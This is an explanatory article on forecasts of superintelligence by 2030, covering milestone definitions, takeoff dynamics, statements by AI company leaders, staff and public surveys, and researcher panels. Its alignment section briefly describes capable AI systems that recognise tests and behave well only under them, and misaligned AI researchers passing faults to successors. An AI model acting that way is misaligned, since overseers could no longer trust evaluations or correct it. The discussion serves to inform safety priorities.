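# Expert forecasts of superintelligence by 2030 and how far they should shape alignment priorities

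## What is being predicted when someone says superintelligence by 2030?

Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some heads of AI companies speak of having it within a few years, and some independent forecasters agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, notes that leaders at some of the foremost AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years. AI researchers overall have given later dates for milestones that sound weaker. In the newest survey by the research group AI Impacts, with answers from December 2024, they gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same odds for the automation of every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*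 (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

Some of that gap is disagreement about AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still come to very different dates. But part of the gap exists because people are predicting different events, or base their dates on different assumptions.

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. His "ultraintelligent machine" would outdo any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design a better machine than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that name, which argued that people might be unable to control a superintelligent system if its goals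 differed from theirs.

### The milestones

Five milestones recur in the forecasts, roughly from weaker to stronger.

| Milestone | What it takes | A task that would count towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Write, test and repair the code for an experiment that a human researcher has described |
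| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI | Choose which of fifty possible experiments deserves the computing budget, run it and interpret the result |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches skilled humans across most cognitive work | Take over an accountant's job at an unfamiliar firm and learn the firm's habits in the first month |
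| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Install the electrical wiring in a new home for less than an electrician charges |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take over a stalled cancer research programme and find a treatment that the best specialists could not have found |

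The wording for the automated coder comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A company with an automated coder could still need its human researchers, because automated coding makes experiments faster to run, but someone still has to choose the experiments and learn from them. The group calls this skill research taste. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of AI progress, the superhuman AI researcher milestone is reached only when AI also matches the company's top human researcher in research taste.

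The same term can also mean different things in different forecasts. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier work by the same group, required a superhuman AI researcher to do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. The later model requires only that the AI match the output of the company's best researchers, and drops the requirement that the AIs be 30 times faster and 30 times as numerous. The newer milestone is easier to reach, so a forecaster could predict an earlier date for it without changing any beliefs about AI.

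AGI is the loosest term of the five. OpenAI's charter describes systems that can do "most economically valuable work", which leaves open what counts as most. Sarma and colleagues also cite a definition by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and others, who compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57% on this measure. The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term AGI. It forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), a higher bar that requires AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To qualify, a system with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. For superintelligence, the group keeps that test and also requires the AI to exceed the best human by twice the gap between the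 best human and the median professional.

HLMI does not fit neatly into the order, because superintelligence could exist before it, even though HLMI sounds like the lesser achievement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked about every task. On a plain reading, that includes manual work, and respondents thought AI would need about 17 years to be able to wire a new home. A superintelligence need not be able to do manual work, and it might cost more to run than the people it outperforms.

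Small changes in wording also affect the forecasts. The survey asked some respondents about all tasks and others about all occupations, and in 2023 the answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest, among other possibilities, that respondents pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or that respondents estimated when firms would adopt the machines, though they had been told to consider only feasibility.

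A forecast that mentions 2030 can also concern something far below any of the five. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Some forecasters also use the word "superintelligence" for less capable systems. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, saw a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027, but he was counting any system that could fully automate AI research. Such a system could fall well short of the definition above.

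Forecasts also depend on what counts as reaching the milestone. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide use and from measurable effects on society. Electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Mowshowitz adds the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. This point matters more for safety than the others, and it could come before the public has noticed anything.

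### Timeline and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. Takeoff is the period from the first AI that can automate AI research to superintelligence. Two people can agree that a superhuman AI researcher will exist in 2028 and still be nearly a decade apart on superintelligence, if one expects takeoff to last six months and the other ten years. Someone who forecasts superintelligence by 2030 is therefore predicting both that AI will soon be able to automate AI research and that takeoff will be short.

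The reason to expect a quick takeoff is recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. The easy discoveries are made first, so the process speeds up if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining discoveries get harder, and slows down if it doesn't.

The arithmetic is simple enough to set out. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work, so that 2x means twice as fast. Suppose that the first doubling of uplift in AI research takes *T* months and each later doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before. If *b* is below 1, the doublings crowd together, and even an endless series of them would fit into *T*/(1 − *b*) months. With *T* = 6 and *b* = 0.7 that is 20 months. If *b* is 1.2, the first ten doublings alone take about 13 years. (In practice physical limits would stop the series long before infinity.)

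Whether takeoff is explosive or slow therefore depends on a modest difference in *b*, which is poorly known. The older AI 2027 model put *b* at about 0.7. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated 1.2 for its median case, counting only improvements in research taste, but 38% of its simulations had *b* below 1. Growing computing power and better coding would make takeoff faster than these values suggest. Some simulated takeoffs lasted months, while others stalled until more computing power became available. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-authored the December model, writes that he trusts it less on takeoff than on timelines. Many of its inputs are intuitive guesses.

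For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, some from leading companies and some from universities. The researchers largely agreed that AI would go from assisting with AI development to doing it autonomously. They disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth.

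### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years rather than choosing a single date. A headline then reports one feature of that distribution.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance by the end of 2040, which makes 2040 her median year. It would be accurate to report either that she expects superintelligence around 2040 or that she sees a one in five chance of it by 2030. Her mode, the single most probable year, is probably earlier than her median, because her forecast averages 5% a year from 2027 to 2030 and 3% a year over the next ten years. Unless her probabilities are distributed oddly, the most probable year is around 2030, even though she sees an 80% chance that superintelligence will come after 2030 or never.

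The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues is usually quoted for its median of 2047, but its respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, readers took the title for his prediction. But 2027 was only his mode for the intelligence explosion, and his median had by then moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt more usefully gives two points on his curve, a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031, according to the blog Multiplier.

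Many forecasts are conditional, and people often leave out the condition when they quote them. One common condition is that the milestone arrives at all. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 70% chance of happening this century, with a median year of 2045 if it does. Her chance of it happening by 2045 is then half of 70%, or 35%, and her unconditional median is later than 2045. Comparing her 2045 with another forecaster's unconditional median makes her look more confident of an early date than she is.

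Forecasts can also depend on what people do in the meantime. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also called for a pause, which is consistent because the forecast describes what they expect if nobody acts on that advice. Their figure is therefore not an overall probability for 2027. If a forecaster gives 60% assuming no such slowdown, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule out 2027, the overall probability is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, which is less likely than not. The AI Impacts survey's dates for HLMI assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so they exclude the possibility of a major war, for example.

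### Alignment, and why the date matters to it

Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check them. A modern AI system learns its behaviour from examples and feedback, so developers cannot simply write their intentions into it. In one common form of training, people or other AI models rate the system's outputs, and developers adjust it to produce more of what earns high ratings. This works to the extent that the raters can tell good work from work that only looks good.

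Checking AI systems gets harder as they improve. A competent reviewer can check a twenty-line program, but if an automated coder writes fifty thousand lines overnight, she can check only a sample. If a superhuman AI researcher recommends an experiment, she may have no colleague who can judge whether it was the best choice or whether the system had some other reason for preferring it. A more capable system may also be better at recognising a test and behave well only during it. Good results under supervision would then be weaker evidence of how it will behave unsupervised.

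An early date leaves less time to find methods that work without such checks. In a fast takeoff, AI would also be doing much of the research on its successors, including how to align them, so a fault in the first system could carry over into the next. Lifland and colleagues say that companies "are not on track to align" a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build better AI would leave people in an extremely bad position. Mowshowitz writes that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. Both claims are judgements rather than measurements, and they come from people who want development to slow down. Mowshowitz gives the superhuman AI researcher less than even odds for 2027, and he warns that a plan is also bad if it works only when the crucial events come that year and has no fallback if they take longer.

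## What do people inside the AI companies predict, and how far does their position colour it?

The heads of AI companies have given several early dates, mostly for milestones weaker or vaguer than superintelligence as defined above.

| Who | Where and when | What they expect | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Interview with *Die Welt*, September 2025 | Models that do things people cannot do | 2030 |
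| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Speech in New Delhi, February 2026 | "Early versions of true superintelligence" | Perhaps "a couple of years", so about 2028 |
| OpenAI | Company target, announced October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Possibly 2026, possibly much later |
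| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Press briefing, March 2025 | AGI | Five to ten years, so 2030 to 2035 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Interview with *The Economist*, July 2026 | AI that exceeds "the sum of human intelligence" | About five years, so 2031 |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Post on X, November 2026 | Superintelligence | "Arriving", with no year |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | Podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman | Five to twenty years, so 2030 to 2045 |

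Altman uses the word "superintelligence" loosely. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". AI had already done that in some areas. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins on a scale that no laboratory could match by hand, and it won two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But it is no use outside biology. In the same interview, Altman said that once AI could make scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own, it would start to feel like something "we could properly call superintelligence". A system that made such discoveries only in mathematics could meet that standard even if it could not run a small business.

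Five months later, Altman went further in New Delhi, with a forecast that Hindustan Times' *‘Only a couple of years away from true superintelligence’* calls the most aggressive of any speaker at the summit. Asked afterwards for evidence, he said that an OpenAI model had solved seven of the ten research problems in First Proof, a mathematics challenge, and that AI models had found new results in theoretical physics. These results are impressive, but experts can check answers in both fields, and the results don't show how soon AI will be as good at work where nobody can. According to CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026), Altman also named a harder test when he said future systems could outperform chief executives and leading research scientists. He added, "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration."

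In the best-known line of the speech, Altman said that "if we are right", more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028 (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI's Sam Altman lauds India's leadership in advanced AI tech*, 2026). Some reports left out "if we are right". The claim is also about total capacity. If companies ran enough copies of a system only as capable as an average office worker, the copies' combined capacity could exceed humanity's without any of them being able to do what the best people do.

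Musk's forecast has the same ambiguity. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reports his remark that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence", which could be a larger claim than superintelligence or a claim about the number of chips. Musk has a reputation for rosy predictions, but even he did not quite forecast superintelligence by 2030, since "about and around five years" from July 2026 ends in 2031.

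Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, seems to be using "superintelligence" in its full sense. The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) says he was referring to systems that could outperform the best humans in virtually every field. But that explanation is the news agency's, and Wang gave no year. He said the next year would have great consequences, which is a claim about when people must act. He was responding to an Anthropic researcher's claim to have used the company's Claude model to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers.

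Of those who name a year, Amodei describes the most capable AI. His "powerful AI" would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and work on its own for days or weeks, and a company could run millions of copies of it. That is close to superintelligence, though such an AI might be only slightly smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. His essay said it could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports only Amodei's belief that AI will beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027, which makes the early end of Amodei's range sound like his central forecast.

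OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher is a target, and Altman said when he announced it that the company might totally fail to meet it. Even if OpenAI succeeds, the system might not amount to a superhuman AI researcher, and the length of takeoff would still be unknown. Hassabis and Sutskever both have much to gain from optimism about AI, yet their ranges only begin around 2030. The Hindustan Times notes that Hassabis questioned at the New Delhi summit whether current designs can reach AGI at all. Insiders therefore don't share a single view, and most of those quoted as expecting superintelligence by 2030 expect something less, or expect it a little later.

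### What Anthropic's staff expect

Leaders' statements are few and made for the public, but a survey can ask many insiders and outsiders the same question. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and US adults. They found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

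The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults in August 2026, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered an internal poll the same month, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any firm would use it. The summary adds that the adults came from an online panel that people choose to join, and that Morning Consult weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic's staff poll included every department and was not weighted.

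The public could also answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Counting them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff had no such option, though they could skip a question. These differences are much too small to explain the gap.

The Nobel question sets a fairly low bar, for the same reason as Altman's remark about discoveries. Another answer is closer to the milestones that matter for takeoff. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report, says the median employee expected AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030. That is nearly complete automation, but the last 5% could matter a lot. If the work is a chain of steps, and AI does its 95% instantly while people do the rest at their usual pace, developing a model would take a twentieth of the time it takes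 now, and no improvement in the AI's share could shorten it further. If that 5% includes choosing the experiments, AI would still fall short of a superhuman AI researcher.

Part of the gap between staff and the public comes from their jobs. Many US workers do manual or service work, which they reasonably expect AI to take over more slowly. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian report, gives figures that allow a rough correction. On average, US workers thought AI would be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030. Those in computing, engineering and science said 33%, those among them who regularly used AI said 40%, and Anthropic's staff said 75%. A technical job and regular use of AI therefore account for about 12 points of the 47-point gap, or roughly a quarter. The rest must come from something more specific to the company or its staff.

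### Laboratory researchers and academics

Anthropic surveyed one company and compared it with the general public, most of whom know little about how AI is made. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people and compared insiders with other AI researchers. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so previously. Nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits, a start-up and large technology companies.

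Most of the company researchers saw a clear path of steady improvement from current systems to AI that automates AI research. The academics were more divided, and several expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and a company researcher thought the change would be gradual. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

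The interviews are better evidence of why people hold their views than of how many hold them. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, about one in seven, and people with an interest in the question were probably more likely to accept. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations or contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. One author identified the themes alone, and the team used Claude to sort the transcripts into positions for the charts.

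One interviewee, a researcher who had left a leading company, attributed the divide to experience, because people inside remember what the models could do two years earlier and which objections from that time "just turned out to be false". Company researchers also said that their leaders encourage them to discuss recursive self-improvement. Academics said that their culture treats criticism as a sign of competence, and one said that a colleague who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher believed that academics could lose funding for discussing the idea. Academics therefore have professional reasons to sound sceptical, just as company researchers have reasons to sound confident, so neither group is a neutral standard for judging the other.

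### Do insiders know more, or do they have reasons to believe it?

The favourable explanation for insiders' predictions is that they have seen more. IT之家 notes that Anthropic's staff often try models before release and have larger budgets for using AI. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff said AI cut a suitable task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The company's chief economist, Peter McCrory, estimates that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI.

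One of the survey's results seems to count against this. Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do today. About a quarter of each group thought that current systems could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. TecnoAndroid argues that if better access explained the gap, the two groups would also judge today's systems differently, but they differ mainly over how fast AI will improve.

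That argument is weaker than it looks, because the two groups may have reached the same percentage from different kinds of knowledge. An engineer who has tried to get Claude to run a study knows something different from a member of the public who has read about one. Insiders may also know the rate of progress best. Someone who has seen three generations of models before the public did could agree with outsiders about today's systems and still have better grounds for predicting the next ones. This advantage should be largest for forecasts a few months ahead. The outcome by 2030 depends on things that insiders can learn little about from an unreleased model, such as whether computing power keeps growing and whether AI learns to choose good experiments.

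If insiders are seeing the future early, outsiders should come to agree with them, which McCrory estimates would take about eighteen months. There is already a faint sign of this. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September 2026, 44% of adults expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39%, but no other answer moved as much. The public's answers implied economic growth of 5.6% for 2030, only slightly up from 5.4%, while the staff's August answers implied 17.1%.

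Selection could produce much of the gap, even if nobody learned anything from working at the companies and nobody was dishonest. People who expect AI to transform the world soon have a strong reason to work at a company that is building it, and people who think the idea is silly tend to go elsewhere. Some company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the companies. Anthropic doesn't recruit from the general public, 39% of whom expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If it did, selection alone would produce its 91% only if believers were about 16 times as likely as other people to end up there, which seems too much. If 70% of the people it might hire already expected such a discovery, believers would need to be only about four times as likely to join, which is easy to believe.

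Staff who are hired partly because they share a belief, and who then discuss it every day, don't form their opinions independently. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than 1,334 independent opinions would be. They may still be right, and those who held the belief before they joined may have been right then too.

AI companies also have a financial motive to predict that superintelligence will arrive soon. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that the key to doing so is "managing investor expectations and showing revenue growth". Early dates help companies to raise money, attract staff and get the attention of governments. The motive is strongest for chief executives speaking in public. An engineer gains almost nothing by exaggerating in an internal poll, though anyone who owns shares in an AI company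 has a reason to hope that the optimists are right, and hope can affect belief. I think money explains more about how leaders word their claims than about what the staff believe.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to ask employees for their forecasts on their first day and again a year later. If selection is the main cause, new staff should already predict early dates when they join and change little afterwards. If information is the main cause, their forecasts should start closer to those of other people in their field and shift as they see more. Comparing employees who use unreleased models with colleagues who don't would also help, as long as the company didn't grant access based on their views.

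The four former company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues had mixed views of the path to automated AI research. This is consistent with working inside a company shaping people's views to some extent, but four people are too few to settle it. Resignations are stronger evidence when people give up something to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. He has continued to forecast early dates, so money probably does not explain his view. Selection might, because he was already writing about early dates before he joined.

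Leaders have also begun to say and do things that seem to go against their interests. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development, and Altman agreed. IANS's *Sam Altman backs call for slower AI development* (2026) reports that Altman thought OpenAI was unlikely to go public that year, so he was not promoting an imminent share sale. According to Webindia123's *I love people more* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month despite the competitive cost, and Anthropic later delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve.

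The words are weaker evidence than the delays. A warning that a product may soon be too intelligent to control also advertises the product, and common limits would also bind OpenAI's competitors. On 1 December, the day that report appeared, Altman said on stage at an Amazon event that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). A pause is harder to dismiss as marketing because it costs money and gives rivals time to catch up.

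Even a costly pause mainly shows that leaders are sincere about the danger. OpenAI said it stopped to work on safety and security, but a company might do that because of faults in its present models, even if it thought superintelligence was twenty years away. People can also give up a great deal for a belief that turns out to be false. These acts are therefore good evidence that early dates are more than a sales pitch, but much weaker evidence that the dates are right.

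Outsiders can currently check some of what insiders claim, because companies release most of their models and others can test them, but that may not last. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release it. If companies keep it, insiders' forecasts would rest on better private evidence than they do today, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether insiders were exaggerating.

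## What do surveys of researchers and forecasters say?

Company staff and academics both have reasons to favor particular forecasts, so it helps to survey larger and more varied groups. However, the wording of a question can shift survey answers by decades, and the best-known survey is already old.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times.

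| Round | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds by which machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the numbers of respondents, Grace and colleagues give the dates up to 2023, and Portfolio gives the 2024 dates. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) originally gave the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059. Respondents were asked to judge HLMI without counting tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

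The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Researchers thought HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Only eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passing of time.

Their answers about particular tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do tasks such as folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel and replicating a machine learning paper. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected date moved earlier by only one year on average. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had already asked about in 2016, researchers in the later rounds gave later dates for 15.

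Researchers therefore revised their forecasts for when AI could do everything much more than their forecasts for most of the listed tasks. This may be reasonable, since they already expected most of the tasks within ten years, which left less room for change, and ChatGPT may have persuaded them that one system could learn many tasks at once. But the difference also suggests that the HLMI date partly reflects a general impression of how fast the field is moving, and such impressions can change quickly.

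AI Impacts published the newest survey answers in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting them. When the respondents answered, they had not seen any of the models from 2025 or 2026. Given how they reacted to ChatGPT, they might well give an earlier date now.

### How the wording changes the answer

In every round, the date for occupations has been at least 56 years later than the date for tasks. This gap between the last two columns of the table is hard to justify, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

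*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that different people answered the two questions, so the 69-year gap doesn't mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs about AI. Nearly all of the gap must therefore come from differences between the questions.

The earlier questions are one likely cause of the gap. Before giving a date for "all occupations", people in the occupations group gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of an existing job that would be among the last for machines to take over. Someone who has just thought about such a job will probably give a later date than someone who starts with the abstract idea of a task. Also, only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without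 major disruption.

A second wording effect is smaller but still large. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half for the probability that it would be feasible by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, the first group's forecast reached 50% in 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's reached 50% in 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two forecasts.

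Even the later of those answers was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. The shift towards earlier dates is therefore better established than any particular date.

Researchers also have to turn the answers into a forecast. Each respondent gives only three points, such as a 10% chance in five years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 60. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, argues that both steps involve judgement and advises against quoting a single median year. When he combined the answers about tasks and occupations, he found a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A 20% chance by 2048 is lower than the summary "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" would suggest.

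There is some reason to trust the earlier dates more. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At the same rate of progress, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years that researchers gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for occupations. But human-level performance in one area of AI is much easier to reach than human-level performance on every task, and researchers may misjudge how far their area still has to go.

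### Who answers

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses for the 2024 round and received 2,052 replies. The response rate was 10%, down from 15% in 2023. Removing people who had been invited by mistake left 1,580. One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had not bothered to open the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly argued that the survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view.

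Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This suggests that the respondents were a fairly representative mix of people, but we still don't know what those who didn't reply believe. If the tenth who replied gave HLMI a 16% chance by 2030 and everyone else would have said 6%, the true average among those invited would be 7%. Nobody has shown that the gap is nearly that large, but with a 10% response rate, it could be.

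Other biases could make the dates too late. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds names. Their staff tend to expect faster progress. The mix of countries also matters. In the first three rounds, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

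The same respondents' median date was well after 2030, but Portfolio reports that 72% of them favoured more or much more AI safety research. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Respondents were split on which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

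### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) offers recent forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and 264 of the experts and superforecasters who completed it had also completed the first wave in the summer of 2025.

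The institute set a high bar for AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote in the institute's summary instead describes the milestone as AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work. These definitions differ because an AI could outperform nine out of ten tax lawyers and still perform worse than the best one.

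The panel forecast whether more than half of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

Those years assume that AGI comes this century, so the overall chances are lower. The chance is about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because the institute took the median of each answer separately, and multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median expert's overall view.

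This date is later than the one from AI Impacts, whose respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2042. That is odd because HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human labour, so it should be harder to reach than the institute's AGI. AI Impacts' respondents also answered more than a year before the panel did. The panel's date may be later partly because a majority of the panel has to agree that AGI exists, which could take years of argument after it arrives. The rest of the gap could be due to different people, different wording, or AI Impacts' averaging of whole curves, which gives more weight to a minority with very early dates.

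The panel's other answers suggest that it expects a lot from AI even without AGI. The institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a total of 35%. That is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the difference may arise because the 35% is an average and the 20% is a median, since a few very high answers can pull an average above the median. But some experts probably also think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

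The experts' average on this scale rose by only 0.2 in the nine months after the first wave, and the superforecasters' by 0.4. Over the same months, AI improved faster than some of their forecasts allowed for. The research organisation METR measures the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate. When the eighth wave opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A missed forecast about software tasks doesn't show that the AGI dates are wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted that year no better than people who expected it later.

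The experts also disagree widely, which the medians do not show. Sarma and colleagues cite an earlier question to the panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

### The dispute over "23% by 2030"

For the panel's first wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the "slow" one a 28% chance.

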